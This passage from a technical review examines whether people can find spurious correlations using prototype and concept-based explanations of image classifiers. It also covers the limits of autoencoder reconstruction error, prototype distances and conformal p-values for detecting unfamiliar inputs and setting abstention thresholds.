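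Handwritten digits have no hand-built code, so Ross and colleagues trained a model with some labels to give the digit's identity its own control. People completed 73% of the tasks with this model and 38% with a plain autoencoder. Both figures are somewhat too high because the researchers left out anyone who solved none of the seven tasks, but the gap is large. In a separate experiment, ten students thought aloud as they worked, and all ten found the model with the digit control easier to understand than the autoencoder. The students who named this control independently chose names like "number", "digit" and "class". The control works much like a category of prototype slots, so this is good evidence that people can learn what slots mean by trying them out.

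Students who used the digit model with five continuous controls rated their understanding at 3.6 out of 5, while those who used a version with ten rated theirs at 2.4. The online workers' success rate hardly changed with the number of controls, so people may be able to operate a model with more controls without feeling that they understand it.

Ross and colleagues did not plant faults for people to find, but one pilot participant noticed that two controls of the variational autoencoder both moved the shape diagonally. A clean code would have separated horizontal from vertical movement. The researchers' measurements of the code agreed with the participant's description. Changing a code's entries by hand can therefore reveal that they combine properties that should be separate, at least to an attentive user of a small model.

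Another version of the test, which participants could do by comparing pictures, was much less informative. They saw examples with low, medium and high values of one entry and had to say which group a new picture belonged to. On the curves, they were right 81% of the time with the plain autoencoder and only 65% with the hand-built code. They matched the pictures by eye, and the interviews indicate that they did little to work out what the entry meant. Checking a reconstruction against its original is also a matching task, so a user could do it well for a long time without learning how the network's code works.

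### When nobody says what to look for

Sixt and colleagues gave participants a list of five attributes to judge, but a user in practice has no such list and may never think of the attribute that matters. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested how much this changes the result. Their motivating example is an engineer who receives a network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a tag the hospital adds to its images.

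They created such networks by adding a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of a single class. To confirm that a network relied on the added signal, they put the signal into images that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as faulty if it then reassigned more than 85% of these images to the signal's class, and as sound if it reassigned fewer than 10% for each of the signals.

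Two hundred people then assessed classifiers of dog breeds. About half of them had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious signals and told the other group nothing. Participants saw one of four displays: a SmoothGrad saliency map; TCAV scores, which measure how much a class depends on concepts chosen by a person; the training images with the most influence on the prediction; or the predictions alone. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

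| Display | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions alone | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both the warning and the concept scores rejected the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of these explanations is effective when the user doesn't know about the fault. I read the results slightly less harshly. Without a warning, the median rating of the faulty model was 3 with any of the explanations and 4 with predictions alone, so the explanations made people more cautious. With saliency maps and concept scores, people were also more cautious about the faulty model than about the sound one. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and an undecided engineer might well approve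 the model for use in the hospital.

Recommendations also measure detection only indirectly. In pilot studies by Sixt and colleagues, people said a model was fit for use even when they knew it was biased. Some participants here may also have noticed the fault but not considered it serious.

Unknown faults are hard to find with explanations of individual predictions because the user has to look at the right input. A saliency map can't highlight a hospital tag on an X-ray that has none, so a user who doesn't suspect the tag has to come across a tagged image by chance. Even then, the map may mislead. For dog photographs with an added tag, Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps with an ideal map that marked only the tag, using a similarity score on which 1 means identical. The four saliency methods scored between 0.71 and 0.88 for networks that relied on the tag, and between 0.73 and 0.81 for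 networks that ignored it. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it, much as a white dot in a reconstruction is weak evidence that a swapping network uses the dot.

The researchers had difficulty detecting the blurred background even when they looked for it. As with compressed photographs, people have little chance of noticing a confounder in any display if they can hardly see it.

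*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a common score for how well different kinds of explanation reveal unknown spurious correlations, and takes the more hopeful view that some of them may do so. The score rates the explanation method but doesn't measure whether a person would notice what the method reveals. The ratings of the 200 participants are more direct evidence of that.

Unlike explanations of individual predictions, prototypes let a user see the confounder without first finding a suitable input, because they come from the training data, where the confounder is common. This works only if the confounder is visible and the user looks at the right prototype, which can take a long time to find.

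### Searching through 1,509 prototypes

*Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* by Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025) describes such a search. The researchers used training photographs of 200 bird species and added a coloured square to every photograph of the first 100, with a different colour for each species. They trained a ProtoPNet on these photographs and deliberately chose a version that depended on the squares. They judged 27 of its 1,509 prototypes (1.8%) to be clearly confounded, because each of the 27 and its three most similar training patches showed only a coloured square.

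The participants were online workers, who needed no particular expertise. They learned about the coloured patches from the instructions, and their task was to remove every prototype that focused entirely on one. They earned a $10 bonus if they removed all such prototypes within 30 minutes.

Fifty-one people completed the task. Donnelly and colleagues rejected 20 submissions because the participant had found two or fewer of the 27 prototypes, or had removed more than two that came from photographs without a square. Only four people earned the bonus. The 31 people whose work the researchers accepted removed 81 prototypes on average and took about 34 minutes.

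These results show that untrained people can find conspicuous faults among many prototypes, but that a large share of them don't do it well. The fault could hardly have been easier to recognise, and participants knew exactly what it looked like. The average for the accepted submissions also overstates how well the group did, because it leaves out the people who did worst.

It is hard to tell how many of the 81 removals were mistakes, because the list of 27 included only the clearest cases and many other prototypes may have shown part of a square. Donnelly and colleagues examined the repaired network of one participant who had found all 27. It still contained seven prototypes that lay mostly on a coloured square, which the participant had missed.

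Their main contribution is a fast way to carry out the removals. It keeps the encoder and the prototypes fixed and looks for all the settings of the final layer that classify the training images almost equally well. If w* is the best list of weights, ℓ(w*) its loss and θ the highest acceptable loss, these settings are approximately the lists w that satisfy

(w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*) ≤ 2(θ − ℓ(w*))

The matrix H describes how quickly the loss rises as the weights move away from w*. To remove prototype j, the program keeps only the settings in which the prototype's weight, w_j, is zero, and the remaining weights adjust to compensate. If no such setting exists, the program warns the user that the network needs that prototype. The computations for a whole session took 2.1 minutes on average.

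After the removals, accuracy on photographs without squares was half a percentage point lower. The network evidently had enough other prototypes to classify birds almost as well without the confounded ones.

Donnelly and colleagues used the warning when they examined a skin-lesion network themselves. They found that ten of its 21 prototypes either responded to something other than the lesion or duplicated another prototype. Removing nine of them raised accuracy slightly, from 70.4% to 71.0%. The program warned against removing the tenth, and when they removed it anyway along with the other nine, accuracy fell to 57.9%. A user may thus learn that the network depends heavily on a suspicious prototype, in which case deleting it is not enough.

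### Marking concepts for removal

In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) address this problem using two data sets with known confounders. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. In MetaShift, which contains photographs of cats and dogs, the confounder is whether the scene is indoors or outdoors. They trained two kinds of concept model on each data set. One learned 100 to 200 visual concepts, each illustrated with ten image patches, and the other used 10 to 30 named concepts, such as "beach" or "hooked seabird beak".

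Six computer science graduate students marked the concepts the models should not use. Their instructions explained shortcut learning with the example of a network that recognises wolves by the snow behind them. For the image patches, the instructions asked the students to mark concepts that did not focus on the correct object. For the named concepts, the instructions stated that some on the list were potentially spurious.

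Two students examined each model. When judging image patches, they agreed 97.9% of the time for Waterbirds and 82.4% for MetaShift, but when judging named concepts, they agreed only 51.4% and 44.8% of the time. The high agreement on patches is encouraging, although two people can easily agree this often if both leave most concepts unmarked. Agreement on names may have been lower because one student kept a word such as "green" since some birds are green, while the other removed it since grass is green. A patch shows whether the model matched the bird or the grass.

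Enouen and Galhotra did not report how many of the faulty concepts the students found. They measured the effect on accuracy for the worst-performing combination of class and background, such as waterbirds on land. This accuracy is low when a network relies on the background.

| Model and data | Original | After removal | After removal and special retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image patches, Waterbirds | 71.9% | 74.4% | 79.4% |
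| Image patches, MetaShift | 52.4% | 55.0% | 57.3% |
| Named concepts, Waterbirds | 25.8% | 13.9% | 51.9% |
| Named concepts, MetaShift | 84.5% | 73.9% | 89.3% |

Removing the marked concepts helped a little when the model had many others to use and did harm when it had few. Ordinary retraining after the removal didn't reliably fix the problem, because the model could start using the background again through concepts such as "water" and "bamboo" that it had relied on less before.

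The special retraining scores every training image on the concepts the students marked and gives more weight to images that break the usual pairing of concept and class, such as a waterbird in a forest. It also pastes or blends pictures of the marked concepts into images that follow the usual pairing. This makes the background less useful for predicting the label. The gains varied widely from run to run, especially with named concepts on Waterbirds, where the standard deviation was 16 percentage points.

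Enouen and Galhotra also had a language model, GPT-3.5, mark the named concepts. It was given only the names and a description of the task. After the special retraining, accuracy on the worst group was 58.3% for Waterbirds and 87.5% for MetaShift, about the same as with the students' marks. A person therefore adds little at this step when a concept's name makes the fault obvious.

Asking whether a concept belongs to the object, as the students did, reveals when a model relies on the background but not when it uses a shortcut within the object. A bird model that infers wing colour from the head would pass, since the head is part of the bird. Participants also knew about both faults, the coloured squares and the backgrounds, in advance. Both experiments therefore agree with the findings of Adebayo and colleagues, whose participants rejected a faulty model only after a warning.

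### Foreseeing failures

People can sometimes predict that a system will fail without knowing which fault is responsible. Vamshi and Yang (2026) tested this in *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* with a program that had learned by trial and error to drive a simulated racing car. Their method selects one typical game image as the prototype for each action, such as accelerating or turning left.

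One group of 25 people saw these prototypes. Another 25 read only that the car had learned from millions of simulations and that no explanation was available. Both groups then saw the same 20 scenes and rated on a five-point scale whether the car would drive safely. The car handled all ten scenes from the normal game but failed in all ten of the others, which contained new types of road and red obstacles.

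The groups gave similar ratings to the normal scenes. In the altered ones, people with prototypes expected more trouble, while people without them tended to overestimate the car's safety. Vamshi and Yang plot these results but do not state the size of the difference or test its significance, so it is hard to know how strong the evidence is.

The design also makes it unclear what the participants understood. The car failed in every unfamiliar scene and succeeded in every familiar one, so a person could do well just by noticing that a scene didn't resemble the prototypes. That skill would help people recognise unfamiliar inputs, and decoded prototypes might support it too. It would not help with a confounder, which misleads a network on inputs that look ordinary. A stronger test would have included familiar scenes in which the car failed and unfamiliar ones that it handled well.

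### Four ways to inspect a concept

The successor to the swapping network gives users more ways to search for faults. The system in *Neural Concept Binder* encodes each object in a scene as several vectors, which ideally represent separate properties such as colour and shape. It then groups similar vectors into clusters, and each cluster counts as a concept. A new object receives the concepts whose stored vectors are closest to its own. The paper describes four kinds of inspection:

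- Implicit inspection shows examples of a concept, either stored ones or other images that the system assigns to it.
- Comparative inspection shows examples of two concepts, so that the user can look for the difference.
- Interventional inspection replaces one of an object's vectors with that of another concept and decodes the result, to show what the object would look like with that concept.
- Similarity inspection shows which concepts have similar vectors. If two concepts are close together in the network but look unrelated to a person, the encoder may have mixed up properties.

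Only interventional inspection needs the decoder. It resembles the task that Ross and colleagues set, and their results suggest that people could learn a good deal from it. In implicit inspection, the user sees several real examples and can tell what varies within a concept, which is hard to do from a single decoded picture. A user can also combine the two methods. After noticing that every "triangle" in the examples is blue, the user could turn a triangle red and see whether the system still assigns it the same shape concept.

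A user who finds a fault can merge two concepts, delete one, or add new examples. *Neural Concept Binder* tests merging and deleting on Sudoku puzzles in which pictures of objects replace the digits. All the objects that stand for a 1, for example, might be yellow spheres. A simple classifier learns which concepts belong to each digit from up to ten examples per digit, and a standard solver then completes the puzzle. Small faults in the concepts have large effects because one misread object can make the puzzle unsolvable. With ten examples per digit, the unrevised system solved about half of the puzzles.

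GPT-4 and a simulated human user each received example images of every concept and decided which concepts to merge or delete. The simulated user's revisions substantially increased the number of solved puzzles, especially when there were few examples per digit. GPT-4's revisions also helped in that case, but they reduced the number of solved puzzles when there were more examples. GPT-4 described the same kinds of object inconsistently and so merged or deleted too many concepts. The paper labels the simulated user's result "human", but no human participants looked at the images. The gap between the two results shows that the benefit of revision depends heavily on careful judgement, and a real user's result might fall anywhere between them or below both.

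In another experiment, the large cubes that defined one class were always grey in the training images, which made colour a confounder. The researchers extracted the five concepts that a classifier relied on for this class and inspected examples of each. Four involved grey, one of them mixed with red, and the fifth meant "large". The classifier's rule was "a large gray object", with no mention of a cube. Switching off the grey concepts improved accuracy on test images without the confounder and worked better than retraining the classifier to avoid grey.

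Stammer and colleagues hoped people would detect this kind of systematic fault, and inspecting the concepts made it easy to read. To find it, the researchers also had to know which concepts the classifier used, because pictures of the concepts alone would have shown only that the system can recognise grey. They had chosen a data set in which grey was the confounder, so the experiment does not show whether someone who did not know this would have become suspicious of a rule about large grey objects.

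## What reconstruction error says about an unfamiliar input

Every check described so far depends on a person looking at pictures, but a computer can calculate the reconstruction error by itself. Stammer and colleagues therefore suggested using a threshold on this error as a rough sign of whether the network recognises the concepts in a new image. This assumes that a network redraws familiar images more accurately than unfamiliar ones. The assumption can fail because a network with a very limited code makes sizeable errors on familiar images, and a more flexible one may redraw unfamiliar images almost perfectly.

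### An easy case

A classifier trained to tell kittens from puppies has to choose one of the two even when the picture shows a kumquat. Bui and Marks (2020), in *Autoencoder Watchdog Outlier Detection for Classifiers*, proposed guarding such a classifier with a separate autoencoder, which they call a watchdog. If the autoencoder's reconstruction error on a picture exceeds a threshold, the system treats the classifier's answer as invalid.

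A watchdog trained on 50,000 handwritten digits was tested on 10,000 new digits and 10,000 pictures of clothing. Its reconstruction error, the square root of the summed squared pixel differences, can range from 0 to 28 for images of this size. The error averaged about 2.4 for the digits and 7.9 for the clothing.

The difference is clear, but the test was easy. A jacket fills much more of the image than a pen stroke, so even a network that always drew a black square would make larger errors on the clothing. Bui and Marks also point out that an unfamiliar picture may happen to lie close to the images the autoencoder can draw, and then the watchdog raises no alarm. They treat an alarm as sufficient evidence of an unfamiliar input, but a concept swapping network can also have a large error on an ordinary image.

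### Where the error comes from

A swapping network draws only one picture for each concept code, so even familiar images have some error. Call the picture for code c g_c, and let μ_c be the pixel-by-pixel average of the n training images with that code. The total squared error on those images is

Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − g_c‖² = Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − μ_c‖² + n‖μ_c − g_c‖²

The decoder can reduce only the second term, which reaches zero when the decoder outputs exactly the average of the images that share a code. The first term measures how much those images differ from one another, and training cannot remove it while they share a code. In the data set of Stammer and colleagues, it comes mainly from random variation in shade.

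For a new image x, the difference from the picture has up to three parts:

x − g_c = (μ_c − g_c) + v + u

The first part of the reconstruction error is the decoder's failure to draw the exact average. The second, v, is ordinary variation within the concepts, such as a lighter blue. The third, u, is whatever is unfamiliar about the image. A threshold applies to the squared size of the whole sum, so it can fail to distinguish a small unfamiliar feature from ordinary variation.

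An invented example shows how easily this happens. A large blue square covers 1,000 pixels, and its shade differs from the average blue by 0.1 in one colour channel. A small yellow square has exactly the average shade except for a five-pixel white spot, which the network has never encountered. White and yellow differ only in the blue channel, where each spot pixel is off by 1. The third row adds a half-circle that the decoder redraws as a full circle, with object and background differing by 1 in one channel.

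| Input | Pixels that differ | Difference per pixel | Summed squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large blue square, familiar | 1,000 | 0.1 | 1,000 × 0.1² = 10 |
| Small yellow square with a spot, unfamiliar | 5 | 1 | 5 × 1² = 5 |
| Large half-circle, unfamiliar | 500 | 1 | 500 × 1² = 500 |

Stammer and colleagues used half-circles and white spots in their experiments on teaching the network new concepts, and they suggested that the error could help identify such novel inputs. On these numbers, it would work well for the half-circle, whose error is far above that of the other two inputs, but not for the spot. The familiar blue square has twice the error of the unfamiliar yellow square with the spot, so any threshold low enough to flag the spot would also flag the blue square.

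Dividing each error by the number of pixels in the object would help in this case. If the small square has 200 pixels, its error per pixel is 0.025, compared with 0.01 for the blue square. But the same spot on an object of 1,000 pixels would give only 0.005. The system would also have to identify which pixels belong to the object, which is harder in a photograph than in a drawing of a square.

### Autoencoders that redraw almost anything

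Letting the code hold more information, such as the exact shade, can reduce the error on familiar images. But the decoder may then use the extra information to redraw unfamiliar images too.

*Bayesian Autoencoders* (2021) reports an extreme case in which networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, closely reconstructed photographs of house numbers. They could do this because they had learned to copy any input. Measures meant to prevent copying, such as forcing most entries of the code to be inactive, did not solve the problem.

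Less flexible autoencoders can still reconstruct some unfamiliar images with low error. *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* (2018) describes one trained only on handwritten 0s, with a code of 16 numbers. It reconstructed some images of other digits with less error than at least 48% of the 0s in the test set, although a person could easily tell those digits from 0s.

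Failures of this kind can affect a whole category of images. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-Based Penalty*, Osada, Takahashi and colleagues (2022) measured how well an ordinary autoencoder's error separates familiar from unfamiliar images. Their measure was the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. Perfect separation gives 100% and guessing gives 50%. For an autoencoder trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 87.0% for photographs of living rooms and 73.7% for bedrooms, but only 7.8% for towers. A tower therefore had a smaller error than a familiar image about 92% of the time. One plausible reason is that photographs of towers contain large areas of plain sky, which are easy to reconstruct. An error threshold low enough to reject a typical tower would also reject many familiar images.

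*Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) explains how an autoencoder can reconstruct an input that is nothing like its training data. Suppose the training data are points on a diagonal line, such as (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). The autoencoder can encode each point as a single number, its position along the line, and decode that number back into the point. The same encoding and decoding also reconstruct (1,000, 1,000) perfectly, although no training point is near it.

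The general proof concerns linear autoencoders, which only take weighted sums of their inputs. With a code of d numbers and data centred on zero, the best linear autoencoder projects each input onto a flat space of d dimensions. If the columns of the matrix V are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span this space, the reconstruction of an input a is aVVᵀ. Now choose any list of d numbers, c, and construct the input a = cVᵀ. Since VᵀV is the identity matrix,

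aVVᵀ = cVᵀVVᵀ = cVᵀ = a

The error is zero however large the numbers in c are, so some inputs with perfect reconstructions lie arbitrarily far from the training data.

Autoencoders used in practice are nonlinear, but many are built from units whose output is zero up to some point and then rises in a straight line. Far enough from the training data, no more of these units switch on or off, so the network behaves like a linear one. Units with an S-shaped response level off instead, which makes low error far from the training data less likely, but they can still produce low error in the empty space between two groups of training data.

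Bouman and Heskes found both kinds of gap in autoencoders that encode handwritten digits as two numbers. After training one on the digits 4, 5 and 7, they searched for codes that decode to images the network could reproduce. One of these images resembled none of the three digits, yet its error was 0.014, while the lowest error on any training image was 8.47. Another autoencoder, trained on 0s and 1s, reproduced a mixture of the two digits with an error of 0.022, compared with at least 1.61 for the training images.

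The decoder generated these images, so the network reproduces them unusually easily, and people are unlikely to encounter them by chance. The gaps also depended on the choice of digits and the random starting values, and some disappeared after one pass through the training data and returned after the next. The experiments therefore don't measure how often the method fails in ordinary use, but they show that a developer cannot rule out such gaps by testing only familiar images.

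### The price of a narrow code

Zhou (2022), in *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, gives two conditions for reconstruction error to be a valid sign that an input is unfamiliar. The input's code must lie in the region occupied by the codes of familiar images, and the decoder must turn every code in that region into a familiar image. An unfamiliar input is then reconstructed as a familiar image, so it must differ from its reconstruction.

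An all-black image shows what can happen when the first condition fails. If a network multiplies its inputs by weights but never adds constants, it encodes black pixels as zeros and decodes those zeros back to black pixels. The error is zero even if the training data contained no black image.

The conditions conflict because a smaller space of possible codes can represent fewer unfamiliar images, but also less of the detail in familiar ones. In *Geometric instability of out of distribution data across autoencoder architecture* (2022), autoencoders trained on handwritten digits reconstructed unfamiliar characters as digits when the code was small, and as characters that were not digits when the code was large enough.

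A swapping network is at the narrow end of this range. Its decoder receives only the chosen slots, so the code cannot be tailored to an unfamiliar image. If an input activates a combination of slots that never occurred in training, the decoder's output is unpredictable and would match the input only by coincidence. This is an advantage over the autoencoders that Bouman and Heskes studied, which encoded each input as two numbers that could take infinitely many values. The disadvantage is that the slots cannot record variation in shade, as a continuous code could, and this adds to the reconstruction error.

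Bouman and Heskes describe a similar drawback in autoencoders with an added memory module. The module limits how well the autoencoder can reconstruct unfamiliar inputs, but they say it also severely reduces the quality of reconstructions and makes training more complicated.

Even with a hard code, a few unfamiliar inputs can still have low reconstruction error. If pentagons and circles share a slot, the decoder produces a blend of the two. An input that looks exactly like this blend and activates the same slots would have almost no error, less than any real pentagon or circle.

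Zhou's solution is to reconstruct image features instead of pixels. A classifier extracts the features, and the autoencoder reconstructs them from a code based on class probabilities. For familiar images, one probability is close to 1 and the rest are close to 0, so the code resembles choosing a single slot. Zhou tested the changes one at a time on a network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, using crops from other photographs as unfamiliar images. The existing pixel-based method had an AUROC of 89.2%. Switching to features reduced it to 36.7%, because classifiers tend to produce small feature values for unfamiliar images, which lead to small squared errors. Dividing the error by the magnitude of the feature vector raised the AUROC to 98.6%, and the complete method reached 99.4%.

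Reconstruction error can thus be a very good signal of an unfamiliar input when it measures the right thing. But Zhou's method reconstructs a list of features rather than a picture, so a person has nothing to inspect.

### Combining reconstruction with distance to prototypes

Orglmeister, Bochinski and colleagues (2025), in *Enclosing Prototypical Variational Autoencoder for Explainable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, keep the picture and add a second signal, the distance between an input's code and the prototypes. Their network, ProtoDistVAE, is a variational autoencoder with one prototype per class in the reported experiments. It predicts the class with the nearest prototype. If d_k is the distance to the prototype of class k, the score for that class is

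l_k = −(d_k / α)^β

and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Orglmeister and colleagues set α and β to 2. A code at a distance of 0.2 then scores −0.01 and a code at a distance of 4 scores −4, so small movements near the prototype hardly matter. An earlier design, ProtoVAE, pulled codes strongly towards the prototype even when they were already close, which could make different images end up with the same code. The newer score encloses the codes of a class in a region but lets them differ within it, so the decoder can still use the differences.

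The network measures reconstruction error with LPIPS, which compares the input and its reconstruction using the features of another network, calibrated to human judgements of similarity. Pixel error was a worse sign of unfamiliarity, and networks trained to minimise it produced blurred reconstructions of both familiar and unfamiliar images. The swapping network is trained with pixel error, so it may have the same problem.

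For the distance part, Orglmeister and colleagues tried two scores, the highest class probability and the distance to the predicted class's prototype divided by the sum of the distances to all prototypes. They rescale the distance score and the reconstruction error separately, using the range of values on familiar validation images, and take the larger of the two. An image can therefore count as unfamiliar because its code is far from the prototypes or because its reconstruction is poor.

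The table gives the network's AUROC on OpenOOD, a collection of standard tests in which the unfamiliar images are either similar to the training data ("near") or clearly different ("far"). It lists results for the distance score alone and with reconstruction error added. The last column gives results for a simpler method that measures how far an image is from the nearest training images in the feature space of an ordinary classifier.

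| Training data and type of unfamiliar image | Prototype distance alone | Distance and reconstruction | Nearest training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, near | 91.4% | 99.9% | 96.5% |
| Handwritten digits, far | 93.4% | 100.0% | 96.7% |
| CIFAR-10, near | 76.3% | 80.0% | 90.5% |
| CIFAR-10, far | 76.3% | 90.6% | 92.8% |
| CIFAR-100, near | 64.5% | 65.3% | 79.9% |
| CIFAR-100, far | 62.2% | 74.2% | 82.2% |
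| ImageNet, near | 67.3% | 69.6% | 80.8% |
| ImageNet, far | 78.6% | 80.1% | 98.0% |

The figures are between 0.8 and 14.3 percentage points higher with reconstruction, but reconstruction may not explain the whole increase, because the two versions also used different distance scores and training losses. On photographs, the increase was largest for the far images of CIFAR-10 and close to zero for the near images of CIFAR-100. Even with both signals, the network did worse than the nearest-neighbour method on everything except digits. It also classified only 48.8% of the CIFAR-100 images correctly, against 77.1% for the classifier that method uses.

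The second test used images from a camera on a commuter train. An automatic system had proposed regions that might contain a person or a train, and people had checked the results. The network learned from part of a set of 8,351 images of people and 8,340 of trains. The unfamiliar images were 5,001 regions where the system had wrongly detected an object. ProtoDistVAE classified 99.5% of the people and trains correctly and had an AUROC of 87.9% or 88.8%, depending on the distance score. This put it among the best methods tested. The 0.9-point difference does not measure the value of reconstruction, since both versions included it.

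Orglmeister and colleagues think the network did well because the images vary so little. The images show trains and people from the same angles, with small changes in weather, lighting and colour. This fits the decomposition above, in which less variation among familiar images means that more of the error comes from whatever is unfamiliar. The reconstructions were informative too, because the network often redrew patches of background as something like a person, which anyone comparing an input with its reconstruction could notice.

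### Outlier scores without a decoder

In *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023) use prototypes to find unusual inputs without reconstructing anything. Their method, PCX, examines an already trained classifier. For each prediction, it traces the predicted class's score back through the network to calculate how much each internal feature contributed, which gives a vector ν with one entry per feature. PCX treats these features as concepts, although nobody has named them in advance.

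The vectors from the training images of a class tend to form clusters. Flamingos standing in water might form one and close-up photographs of flamingos another. PCX fits a bell-shaped distribution to each cluster, and the centre of the distribution is a prototype. The score for a new image is the logarithm of its likelihood under the predicted class k:

L_k(ν) = log Σᵢ λᵢ N(ν; μᵢ, Σᵢ)

μᵢ is a prototype, the matrix Σᵢ describes its cluster's spread, and λᵢ is the cluster's weight. A low score marks an outlier. The difference ν − μᵢ also shows which features contributed more or less than usual. In one example, a flamingo prediction relied unusually heavily on water and unusually little on the colour red.

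With classifiers trained on the CUB bird photographs, PCX had an average AUROC of 98.0% for detecting images from unrelated collections, such as rooms, landscapes and textures, compared with 92.0% for the highest class probability. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a score based on the classifier's raw outputs was slightly better than PCX on average. Dreyer and colleagues also ran a harder test, in which the outliers were animals from other classes of the same family. PCX's AUROC was then between 71% and 83%, depending on the network. It fell to between 54% and 58% when they used each feature's strongest activation instead of its contribution to the prediction.

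PCX can also treat a classifier's fault as normal behaviour. An ImageNet classifier labelled a blurred photograph "Windsor tie", and PCX scored the image as ordinary. Many training photographs of ties were low-resolution, so the classifier had learned to use blur as evidence for a tie, and blur became part of the prototype. Similarly, a watermark was the most characteristic feature of the "carton" prototype. An outlier score cannot flag a confounder that is typical of the class, although a person who looks at the prototype may notice it.

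*Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (Heydari, Said and colleagues, 2026) applied PCX to a network that detects cars in drone images of a flood. In one case, the network misidentified a window on a roof as a white car. PCX marked the detection as an outlier because a feature associated with the side windows of white vehicles had contributed too much. A useful warning should catch this kind of mistake, but this is a single example, and the paper does not report how many mistakes PCX catches or how many correct detections it flags.

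Another prototype in the same network represents blurry cars and covers 11% of the training examples. Heydari and colleagues suggest warning the user whenever a detection matches it. This warning depends on what the prototype represents, so it could apply even to a detection that fits the prototype closely.

A swapping network could use a score like that of PCX. Its read-out vectors, taken before the softmax steps, may still indicate how typical an image is of the chosen slot. A developer could record these vectors for the training images in each slot and measure how far a new image's vector lies from them. A harmless change in shade should affect this score less than it affects pixel error, because the encoder has learned to treat the shades alike. The score would miss a white spot if the encoder ignored it. Nobody appears to have tested this on a swapping network.

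### Small errors and wrong predictions

Even a perfect test for unfamiliar inputs would miss many wrong predictions, because networks also make mistakes on familiar inputs. For example, a badly written 4 is still a digit, so the watchdog's autoencoder may reconstruct it accurately while the classifier labels it a 9.

Osada and colleagues demonstrate this more strongly with four sets of CIFAR-10 images, altered slightly to mislead a classifier. The classifier got 57 of 1,024 images right in one set and none right in the other three. The ordinary autoencoder's reconstruction error had an AUROC between 50% and 62% on these sets, so it was close to useless as a warning. Their own method had an AUROC of 92% to nearly 100%. It passes the image through a network that is in theory exactly reversible and measures the rounding errors on the way back, which grow when the input is unusual. Apart from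 those errors, the reconstruction is a copy of the input, so it would give a person little to check.

The swapping network has an advantage here because its decoder draws the prediction, so a wrong colour or shape raises the reconstruction error. A wrong prediction does not change a separate autoencoder's reconstruction.

The rise in error depends on how many pixels a concept affects, which may have little to do with how important the concept is. Suppose a user has taught the network to recognise white spots, and it now fails to detect the one on the small yellow square. The prediction is wrong, but the error is still only 5, half the error for the large blue square, whose concepts are all correct. A bone spur may occupy a tiny part of an X-ray and still change the diagnosis.

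A large error can also accompany a correct prediction. If the large blue square appears on a slightly different background, the remaining 3,096 pixels of the 64 × 64 image may each be off by 0.1 in one channel. This adds about 31 to the error, six times as much as the overlooked spot, even if the network identifies the shape, colour and size correctly.

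## Setting a threshold for abstention

Stammer and colleagues also proposed using the decoder to decide when the network should abstain. For a new image x with reconstruction x̂, the network computes the error E(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² and abstains if E(x) is greater than a threshold t. A lower threshold sends more unfamiliar images to a person, but also more familiar ones. A familiar object in an unusual shade can have a larger error than an object with a small unfamiliar spot, so no threshold catches every unfamiliar image without also flagging some familiar ones. The developer has to decide how many missed unfamiliar images and how many unnecessary abstentions to accept.

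### Thresholds from familiar images

The simplest method uses a percentile. The developer collects familiar images that the network has not trained on, computes their errors and sets t so that 95% of the errors fall below it. About 5% of future familiar images should then have errors above t. The method needs no unfamiliar images, which helps because developers rarely know in advance what these will look like. Training reduces the errors on the training images, so a threshold based on those images would be too low and would reject more than 5% of new familiar images.

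Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study a version with a precise guarantee. The developer again sets aside n familiar images, called the calibration set, and compares each new image with them:

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration images with an error of at least E(x)) / (n + 1)

If 3 of 99 calibration images have larger errors than the new image, p = (1 + 3)/100 = 0.04. A network that abstains whenever p is 0.05 or less would abstain here. The probability that it rejects a familiar image this way is at most 5%.

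The guarantee assumes that the data are exchangeable, which means that every ordering of the calibration images and the new image is equally likely. The new image's error is then equally likely to take any rank among the 100, so its chance of being among the five largest is 5%. This holds for any network and any distribution of errors. The p-value limits false rejections, but it doesn't ensure that the network detects unfamiliar images. If the errors were random numbers, for example, the network would reject only 5% of unfamiliar images, the same as for familiar ones.

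Exchangeability can easily fail in practice. If someone replaces the camera after calibration, every familiar image may have a larger error, and the network could reject far more than 5% of them. *ConfHit* (2026), which uses similar p-values in generative design, mentions extensions for some changes in the input distribution.

Bates and colleagues also point out that the guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets. A developer has just one set, so the share of familiar images that the network rejects may exceed the limit. With 99 calibration images and a limit of 0.05, that share has a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points across calibration sets. With 999 images, it is about 0.7 points. Bates and colleagues construct stricter p-values that are valid for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%, though these sometimes detect fewer outliers. With n calibration images,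 the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so with fewer than 19 images it can never reach 0.05 and the network never abstains.

### Wrong classes in place of unfamiliar images

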